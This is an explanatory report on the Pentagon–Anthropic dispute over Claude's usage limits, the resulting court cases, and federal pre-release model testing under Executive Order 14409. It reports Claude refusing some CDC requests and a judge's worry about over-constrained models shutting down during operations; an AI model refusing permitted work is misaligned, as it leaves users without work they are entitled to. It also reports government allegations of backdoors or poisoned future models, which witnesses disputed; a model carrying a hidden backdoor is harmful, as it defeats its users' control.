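The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", much the same wording that Hegseth's January memo required in all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

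Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made possible things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

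On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the bans. Lin called them "a purely contractual limit" because the company could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or switch the model off. The dispute was therefore mainly about what the Pentagon would promise.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

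He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the kind of access the Pentagon wanted.

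Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting.

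Some agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the risk of dealing with it. The company estimated it would lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue if the measures took full effect.

The Pentagon completed the paperwork after Hegseth's post. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

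### The two statutes

Congress wrote two laws to stop people from tampering with technology that the government buys, for instance by hiding malicious code in it. The Pentagon used both against Anthropic. The laws overlap, but their definitions differ, and challenges under them go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | A 2010 measure for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for federal agencies generally |
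| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Feared conduct** | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| **Systems covered** | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Covered information technology products |
| **Required findings** | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
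| **Main safeguard** | The Pentagon must explain to Congress which lesser measures it considered | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| **Where to challenge it** | A federal district court, under the general law on agency decisions | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

The definitions matter because it is hard to call a company an "adversary" just for openly rejecting a contract term. But "any person" could include a friendly supplier, and "manipulate" can more easily be read to cover restrictions that a developer openly builds into its product.

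Neither law supports everything that Trump and Hegseth announced. Section 3252 does not let the Pentagon exclude a company from other agencies' work. Government lawyers conceded that no statute let Hegseth ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but argued that nobody should have taken his post literally.

### San Francisco: judgment for Anthropic

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. The appeals court for the western states then paused the appeal, at both sides' request, to wait for the result in Washington.

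On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, perhaps through "backdoors". Anthropic's witnesses said this was impossible because a deployed model does not change on its own, the company cannot reach it, and any new version is a separate model which the Pentagon tests before using. The government offered no evidence against this.

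Its explanation then changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin thought this left only "trust" as a reason to single out Anthropic.

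She held that losing the Pentagon's trust does not make a supplier an adversary. She read Section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law's procedures. Hegseth wrote that no lesser measures were available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while still negotiating the contract.

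Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held separately that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. Anthropic saw the papers behind the designation only after it sued.

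Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken no action against Anthropic or only interim steps.

### Washington: judgment for the Pentagon

In the Section 4713 case, by contrast, a three-judge panel refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. In refusing, it did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful.

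The panel was divided at the hearing on 19 May. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026).

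The panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model, and noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract's bans applied to an overseas military operation, which had left the department unsure that Claude would work as needed.

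Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and found them much less serious. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking to another supplier had apparently questioned the use of Claude. The company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that he had no objection to it.

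The judges disagreed partly because they considered different dangers. Lin looked for a reason to suspect sabotage and found none. Katsas also worried that a model could fail because its maker had restricted it too much. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A well-meaning company could cause such a failure, and Section 4713 is easier to apply to that case because the law does not mention an adversary.

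Katsas and Lin disagreed on two constitutional questions, and the different statutes in their cases do not explain why. On speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation. On fair procedure, he held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion on both points a month earlier, in a case about the same events.

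Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is almost certainly missing a "not", because the argument as written would have been a reason to join the majority. Adding the "not" also fits what she said at the hearing.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full appeals court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had not given the advance notice that Section 4713 requires.

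Others have criticised the decision on similar grounds. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) says the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading and argues that Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its criticism is unsurprising given that support, but its members have a practical reason to worry about how far the ruling reaches.

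The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. There is no sign that either side has gone to the Supreme Court over the September ruling.

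The two judgments leave Anthropic with part of the original penalty.

| Measure | Legal basis | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Trump's order to all agencies** | No statute cited in the order | Lin blocked it |
| **Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic** | None, as the government concedes | Lin blocked it |
| **Designation as an adversary's risk to national security systems** | Section 3252 | Lin struck it down |
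| **Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain** | Section 4713 | The appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

A defence contractor can therefore use Claude for its own payroll, but the Pentagon can forbid it from using Claude in work for the department. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment, so the blocked measures could return.

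### The Defense Production Act threat

The judgment describes only one use of the Defense Production Act, Hegseth's warning on 24 February. Lin recorded no order under the Act and no step towards one. Trump later threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic helpful during the phase-out, but did not name the Act.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them before other orders. Typically, a factory with a waiting list has to move the Army's order to the front. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year.

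The government would have a fairly strong case for using the Act to obtain a model that a developer already sells. Anthropic already sold Claude Gov to the government, so an order for more of it would be much like an order for trucks. Anthropic could still argue that the order was unnecessary because other companies were offering similar models.

An order to drop the two bans would be more doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier can turn down a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". It can also turn down an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of its terms of sale, and that it has never supplied Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

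The government could reply that terms of sale mean matters like price and delivery, not a supplier's views on how the Army should fight. Anthropic had also already rewritten its usage policy for the Pentagon, which makes the policy look less like a fixed term. If the rules were still an obstacle, the administration could try to change them, because the Act is broader and lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

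Waiving a contractual ban would require no engineering, since the Pentagon was already running the model. But making Claude refuse less would require Anthropic's staff to train a new model against their own judgment. The company could object to that on the same grounds Apple raised in 2016 against writing software for the FBI.

No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act can remove a developer's usage rules or require it to retrain a model. In the nearest modern precedent, Trump used the Act in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not normally produce. The company was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether the government could force a firm to develop a new product. On the Act's wording alone, the government's case looks strong for compelling supply, arguable for overriding the contract and weak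 for compelling retraining.

The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that required developers to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government could use the power to learn what a developer has built, but it is a poor basis for demanding use of the model itself.

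Lin thought the threat undermined the official reason for the designation, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The Pentagon may have wanted a supply of Claude it could rely on completely and preferred no Claude to an unreliable one, which would explain both the threat and the designation. But this explanation fails if the Pentagon feared sabotage, because a buyer who suspected a supplier of planning sabotage would not force it to keep delivering. Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which is just as hard to reconcile with that fear.

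### A buyer's decision or a punishment

The government's supporters describe the Pentagon as a customer protecting itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, cited the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. Michael said the company's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. A commander could reasonably refuse to rely on getting permission that way.

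Testing cannot remove all the uncertainty about a model. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude itself, it might still have received Claude in its contractors' products.

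The best reply is that the government did far more than a worried customer needed to. The Pentagon could have chosen another supplier, with Anthropic's help, and Lin stressed that it still can. She also pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with unsuitable subcontractors. Rival models are just as opaque as Claude, and removing Claude from the agency that supervises housing finance does not help soldiers. This reply is very strong against the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but weaker against the surviving exclusion, which covers only the Pentagon's own systems and work for them.

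On the other reading, officials punished Anthropic for criticising them, and the best evidence is what they wrote. In a post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE". In his memo, Michael counted Anthropic's public statements as part of the risk, yet he was still trying to make a deal two days later. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Calvert (2026) took a similar view of the "flimsy allegations" in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

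The order of events is the government's best reply to the charge that it punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while it received a security clearance and a contract from the Pentagon. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, and the threat depended on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term, so it would have applied to a private refusal too.

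Lin was not persuaded, because the argument had already reached the newspapers when Hegseth made the threat. The government also told her that the Pentagon worried about secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. She took that as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by signing.

The penalty was probably a response to both the refusal and the public criticism. The ultimatum is good evidence that the refusal triggered it, while the insults and the hurry suggest that anger at the criticism made it broader and harsher. How much each motive contributed matters under the First Amendment, because the government can sometimes defend a penalty by showing that it would have imposed the same one without the criticism.

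It is documented that the government penalized Anthropic after the company refused a contract term, even if the surviving part of that penalty is lawful. Even the judges who ruled for the Pentagon said it excluded Anthropic because of the "refusal to assent to a contract term". In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), all three members of the panel, including Henderson, had already treated a refusal by Anthropic as "the impetus for the determination". The exclusion also covers Anthropic's work as a subcontractor to other firms, which goes beyond the deal the two sides were negotiating.

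### No recorded demand for data, weights or secret access

The documented demand was for a model with fewer restrictions on its use. Hegseth's post called for "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models", and the sentence continues "for every LAWFUL purpose". The second phrase matches the contract term that the two sides had been discussing for months, though the first on its own could suggest that he wanted the weights. Lin's 59-page judgment describes no demand for customers' data, for ownership or a separate copy of the weights, or for a hidden change to the model, and it mentions no request for secret access to Anthropic's own systems.

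The Pentagon already had unusually deep access in one respect, because a working copy of the model was running outside Anthropic's control. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or to a main contractor and had no access to it after that. A monitoring tool on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Lin did not say whether the Pentagon's staff could copy the weights or train the model further, so the judgment does not show that the department fully possessed them.

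The record also contains little about intelligence agencies. The Pentagon made the demand, and although the ban on mass surveillance would matter to the NSA, nothing in the judgment shows that the NSA asked for the ultimatum or the designation. The regulations required a risk assessment from the department's senior intelligence official, but the record does not include it.

None of the claims that Lin listed from Anthropic's complaint alleges that the government demanded the company's model weights or its users' data. Anthropic was accusing the government of abusing its power, so it would have had a strong reason to mention such a demand if it could. However, a classified request would probably not appear in a public court file.

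## Government testing of models before release

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over a model that the department was already using. Developers also let US government officials test models before release. Testers try to find out what a model can do, such as whether it could hack into a bank, while operational users want it to do a job, such as translating intercepts or getting into a foreign network.

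Testers and operational users also get access on different terms. A tester normally has the model for a limited time, often through the developer's servers, and keeps a report of the results but not the model. An operational user can run the model for the length of a contract, sometimes on a classified network, and keeps the model's output. If officials could hold a copy indefinitely on machines the developer cannot see, a test would be hard to tell from operational use.

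### From reports to tests

Until Trump revoked it, Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their own safety tests. It did not require them to hand over the models.

Testing began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian unit of NIST, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to fit its priorities,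 according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also says that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes sense for a test, because testers can't measure how well a model writes attack code if it refuses to write any. The government therefore has documented access to models that are both unreleased and less restricted than the ones customers get.

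The announcement allows evaluators from across government to take part alongside CAISI's own staff, and mentions a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the NSA among the taskforce's members, along with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The NSA therefore had a route to unreleased models before Trump gave it a formal role in June, although the announcement does not specify which agencies' staff had worked on any particular model.

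The agreements also support testing "in classified environments". That would mean installing a copy of the model on an isolated network, and in May many of those networks could not run the newest models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story based on unnamed officials, reported that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed an Nvidia chip that the agencies' classified cloud networks lacked. The shortage had made it harder for the CIA and the NSA to test and use those models.

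### What Section 3 of the June order contains

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access.

The benchmark is a set of tests that scores a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", a term the order does not define. A model that scores above a threshold, which is also classified, becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

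The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The preceding sentence is about choosing the threshold, so on a strict reading he might decide only how high to set it. Defense One and the law firm Wilson Sonsini, like most readers, take the phrase to mean that he decides which models are covered. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director, but he does not need their agreement. The order does not require him to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, on the determination, although the department has a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the framework.

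Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can help choose these partners. If they then had the model for a month before its public release, the government would have a head start of up to two months on the public.

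An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump cancelled its signing in May, hours before the ceremony, and said he "didn't like" parts of it. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reported that companies had pushed for 14 days. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led opposition to the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying launches, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

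In return, the order offers developers "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. It doesn't specify whether "access" means a login to the developer's servers or a copy of the weights, or what happens to any copy after 30 days. Wilson Sonsini writes that the arrangement puts "a pre-release copy" of the model in government hands, which goes further than the order's wording. If an agency broke the order's terms, a developer could not sue under the order, because the final section rules out enforceable rights, but it might have a claim under a separate agreement.

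The last part of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for new models. Congress could still require a licence, and the clause does not affect the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls.

"You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on the day of the signing in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. He is right about the text, which contains no way to opt out of the NSA's assessment or appeal against it. But the agency would struggle to test a model it had not been given, so a developer that declined the program could probably avoid the label until it released the model.

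The order also attaches no duties to the label. The label mainly identifies models that the framework applies to and that CISA may help hospitals, banks and local utilities obtain. Any serious burden would have to come from another law. For example, Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model "a strong candidate" for export controls.

### The framework finished in August

A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the final version to industry on 4 August. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended the meeting, according to Mitchell's Daily Signal report, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation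 framework* (2026) also lists Microsoft.

The administration has kept the text secret, so nearly everything known about its contents is *reported*. Those reports may also be less precise than they seem. In September, Axios reported that officials had not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the document, and that companies were largely working from memory.

According to those sources, a covered frontier model is a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer doesn't release, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework reportedly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risks", and one person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The order, by contrast, concerns only cyber capabilities and relies on a measured threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon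 but was poor at hacking might be covered under the reported definition and not under the order. The loose definition may be there only to tell companies when to come forward, with the classified benchmark then used to decide whether a model is covered, but no source has explained how the two fit together.

Axios' sources said that the models would be kept in high-security environments during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would review them. The framework would also limit employees' access, though Axios did not make clear whether that meant government or company employees. The storage and logs suggest that the government might hold a copy, but the description would also fit a secure part of the developer's own cloud.

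Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these models is more accurate because results from an early version might not apply to the finished product. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a month before launch has little time to fix it, and a lot of money depends on launching on time.

The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. Mitchell's sources said that officials were considering adding them later. The exclusion is awkward for security because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to submit anything to Washington. "China doesn't care about that," a source said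 in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If only American developers of open-weight models took part, they would bear a burden that their main competitors avoided.

It is unclear how much of this was operating by the autumn. According to Axios, companies still did not know in September how they were supposed to approach the government or who would review their models. A White House official said only that work on "implementation" continued.

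### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) of the same order set up a clearinghouse for the software flaws that AI models find. Several companies may now scan the same program with similar models and send its maker thousands of overlapping reports. On 14 July the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that GOLD EAGLE checks that a reported flaw is real, removes duplicates and decides which flaws need urgent attention. It then discloses them through an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, so that software makers can write patches and the organisations most at risk can install them. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that taking part is voluntary and that GOLD EAGLE does not alter the testing process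 in Section 3. Companies that take part share what they know about flaws but do not have to hand over a model.

The NSA's role in GOLD EAGLE is unclear. The clearinghouse is based in the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House's launch statement does not name the NSA. The law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes the NSA's director as a member of the clearinghouse, but the order can be read as making him only someone the Treasury consults. Under either reading, the order gives him a formal connection to the clearinghouse.

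That connection matters because an unrepaired flaw is a way into every system that runs the software. Under a policy the White House published in 2017, a committee decides whether to disclose flaws that agencies discover themselves or keep them for espionage. Neither the order nor the launch statement says whether the NSA may exploit a flaw after a company reports it to GOLD EAGLE and before the maker repairs it. There is no evidence that the agency has done so. But before reporting a serious flaw in its own product, a company might reasonably ask for written assurance that the NSA will not exploit it.

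### Should the NSA or a civilian agency lead?

The administration argued over pre-release testing for weeks before Trump signed the executive order. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA might handle classified testing. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the national cyber director proposed an evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, which Commerce officials opposed. The title comes from The Washington Post's sources, who used the phrase for the quarrel between Commerce and national security aides.

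Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had removed CAISI's May announcement from its site within a week. Reuters got no explanation, but the Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

The case for having the NSA test models starts with its experience. Its staff break into well-defended networks, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target. They also have intelligence, which civilian testers may never see, on which American systems foreign hackers are targeting and what tools they use. If a new model can do something those hackers cannot yet do, the agency can warn the owners of vulnerable systems before the model is released. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in May that it would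 be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department.

Supporters of a civilian lead reply that hacking is only one of the dangers. Uren points out that developers also worry about models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, which are not the NSA's specialty. CAISI had a head start in building tests and a working relationship with the companies. It could also publish findings for businesses to use, which is not possible with a classified benchmark. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he says its published work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped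 American businesses avoid them.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It wants powerful hacking models for its own work, and it now has a lot of influence over which models the government sees early. An official in that position might set the threshold low to see more models, or play down a danger to keep a useful model available. Nobody has shown that either has happened.

A related complaint is that nobody outside the government can catch an honest mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have the necessary secure buildings and take no money from the developers whose models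 they would assess. They are less independent of the agencies, since most of the centres the paper names depend on Defense Department funding.

Himes, Budd and Uren all want both sides involved, and the two cases conflict less than the "knife fight" suggests. The NSA's expertise is a strong reason to let its staff test models early, which they could have done through CAISI's taskforce, but a much weaker reason to give the agency's director the final decision.

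### Using a model under test for real operations

Developers submit models for testing, but nobody has documented whether an intelligence agency may use those models in its own operations. Public descriptions of the two testing arrangements leave most of the practical terms unspecified.

| | CAISI agreements, as announced in May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 and the reported framework |
|---|---|---|
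| **Who runs the model** | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies | Officials from several agencies, reportedly |
| **On whose computers** | Classified environments are possible; otherwise not stated | High-security environments, reportedly; owner not stated |
| **For how long** | Before and after release; no limit stated | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| **Whether copies or results may be kept** | Not stated | Not stated |
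| **Operational use** | Not stated | Subject to "appropriate" requirements on use; details secret |

The closest known case is Mythos, which the NSA reportedly got through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's preview programme for defenders, rather than through either arrangement. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency first used the model on its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive operations. An agency that gets access to a model for defence can evidently widen its use a good deal afterwards.

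There is also some evidence that officials treat operational use as separate from testing. In May, officials told The New York Times that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract to let the NSA keep using the company's products. They said the contract would bar use of the model on Americans' data and would not contain the "any lawful use" term, and that the White House wanted it as a template for other companies. The NSA would have had less need for such a contract if access for testing already covered operations. But the officials spoke before Trump signed the order, and the framework may have different terms.

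Even with a firm ban on using the model, an agency might still obtain real attacks through testing, because a realistic test of hacking skill can produce them. If testers have a model look for flaws in the current version of a popular web browser and it finds a way to break in, they have a working attack on everyone who uses that browser. The agency could keep that attack after giving up the model on the thirtieth day. To prevent this, the developer would need terms that cover the test results as well as the model. Neither the order nor NIST's announcement mentions such terms.

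The framework is supposed to specify the limits on use. In early November the administration was still refusing to release key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

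## Whether the voluntary arrangement is voluntary

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to submit models or to wait for permission before releasing them. A company may still feel it has no real choice if it expects officials to punish a refusal by other means. American courts have considered when an official's request becomes a threat in several cases, but these were about books, insurance and social media rather than AI.

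### When a request becomes a threat

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, so it sent notices listing titles it found objectionable. One wholesale distributor had received at least 35 notices by the time the case began, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). The notices asked for his "cooperation" and usually reminded him that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done, and the distributor stopped selling the listed books.

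The state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Court accepted that the distributor was "free" to ignore the notices, in that refusing broke no law. But it held that his compliance "was not voluntary", because people do not lightly disregard an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun organisations. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. Under the ruling, a plaintiff has to describe conduct that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech, and an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat.

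To decide whether an official coerced someone, many lower courts weigh the official's words and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Justice Neil Gorsuch called these factors only "guideposts", SCOTUSblog reported. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that judges often have to look at all the circumstances because the line between persuasion and coercion isn't always clear.

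A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how hard it can be to prove that official pressure caused a company's decision. Two states and five social media users had sued over federal officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing to seek an injunction. It reasoned that the platforms had "independent incentives" to moderate content and that the lower courts had not tied particular removals to particular requests.

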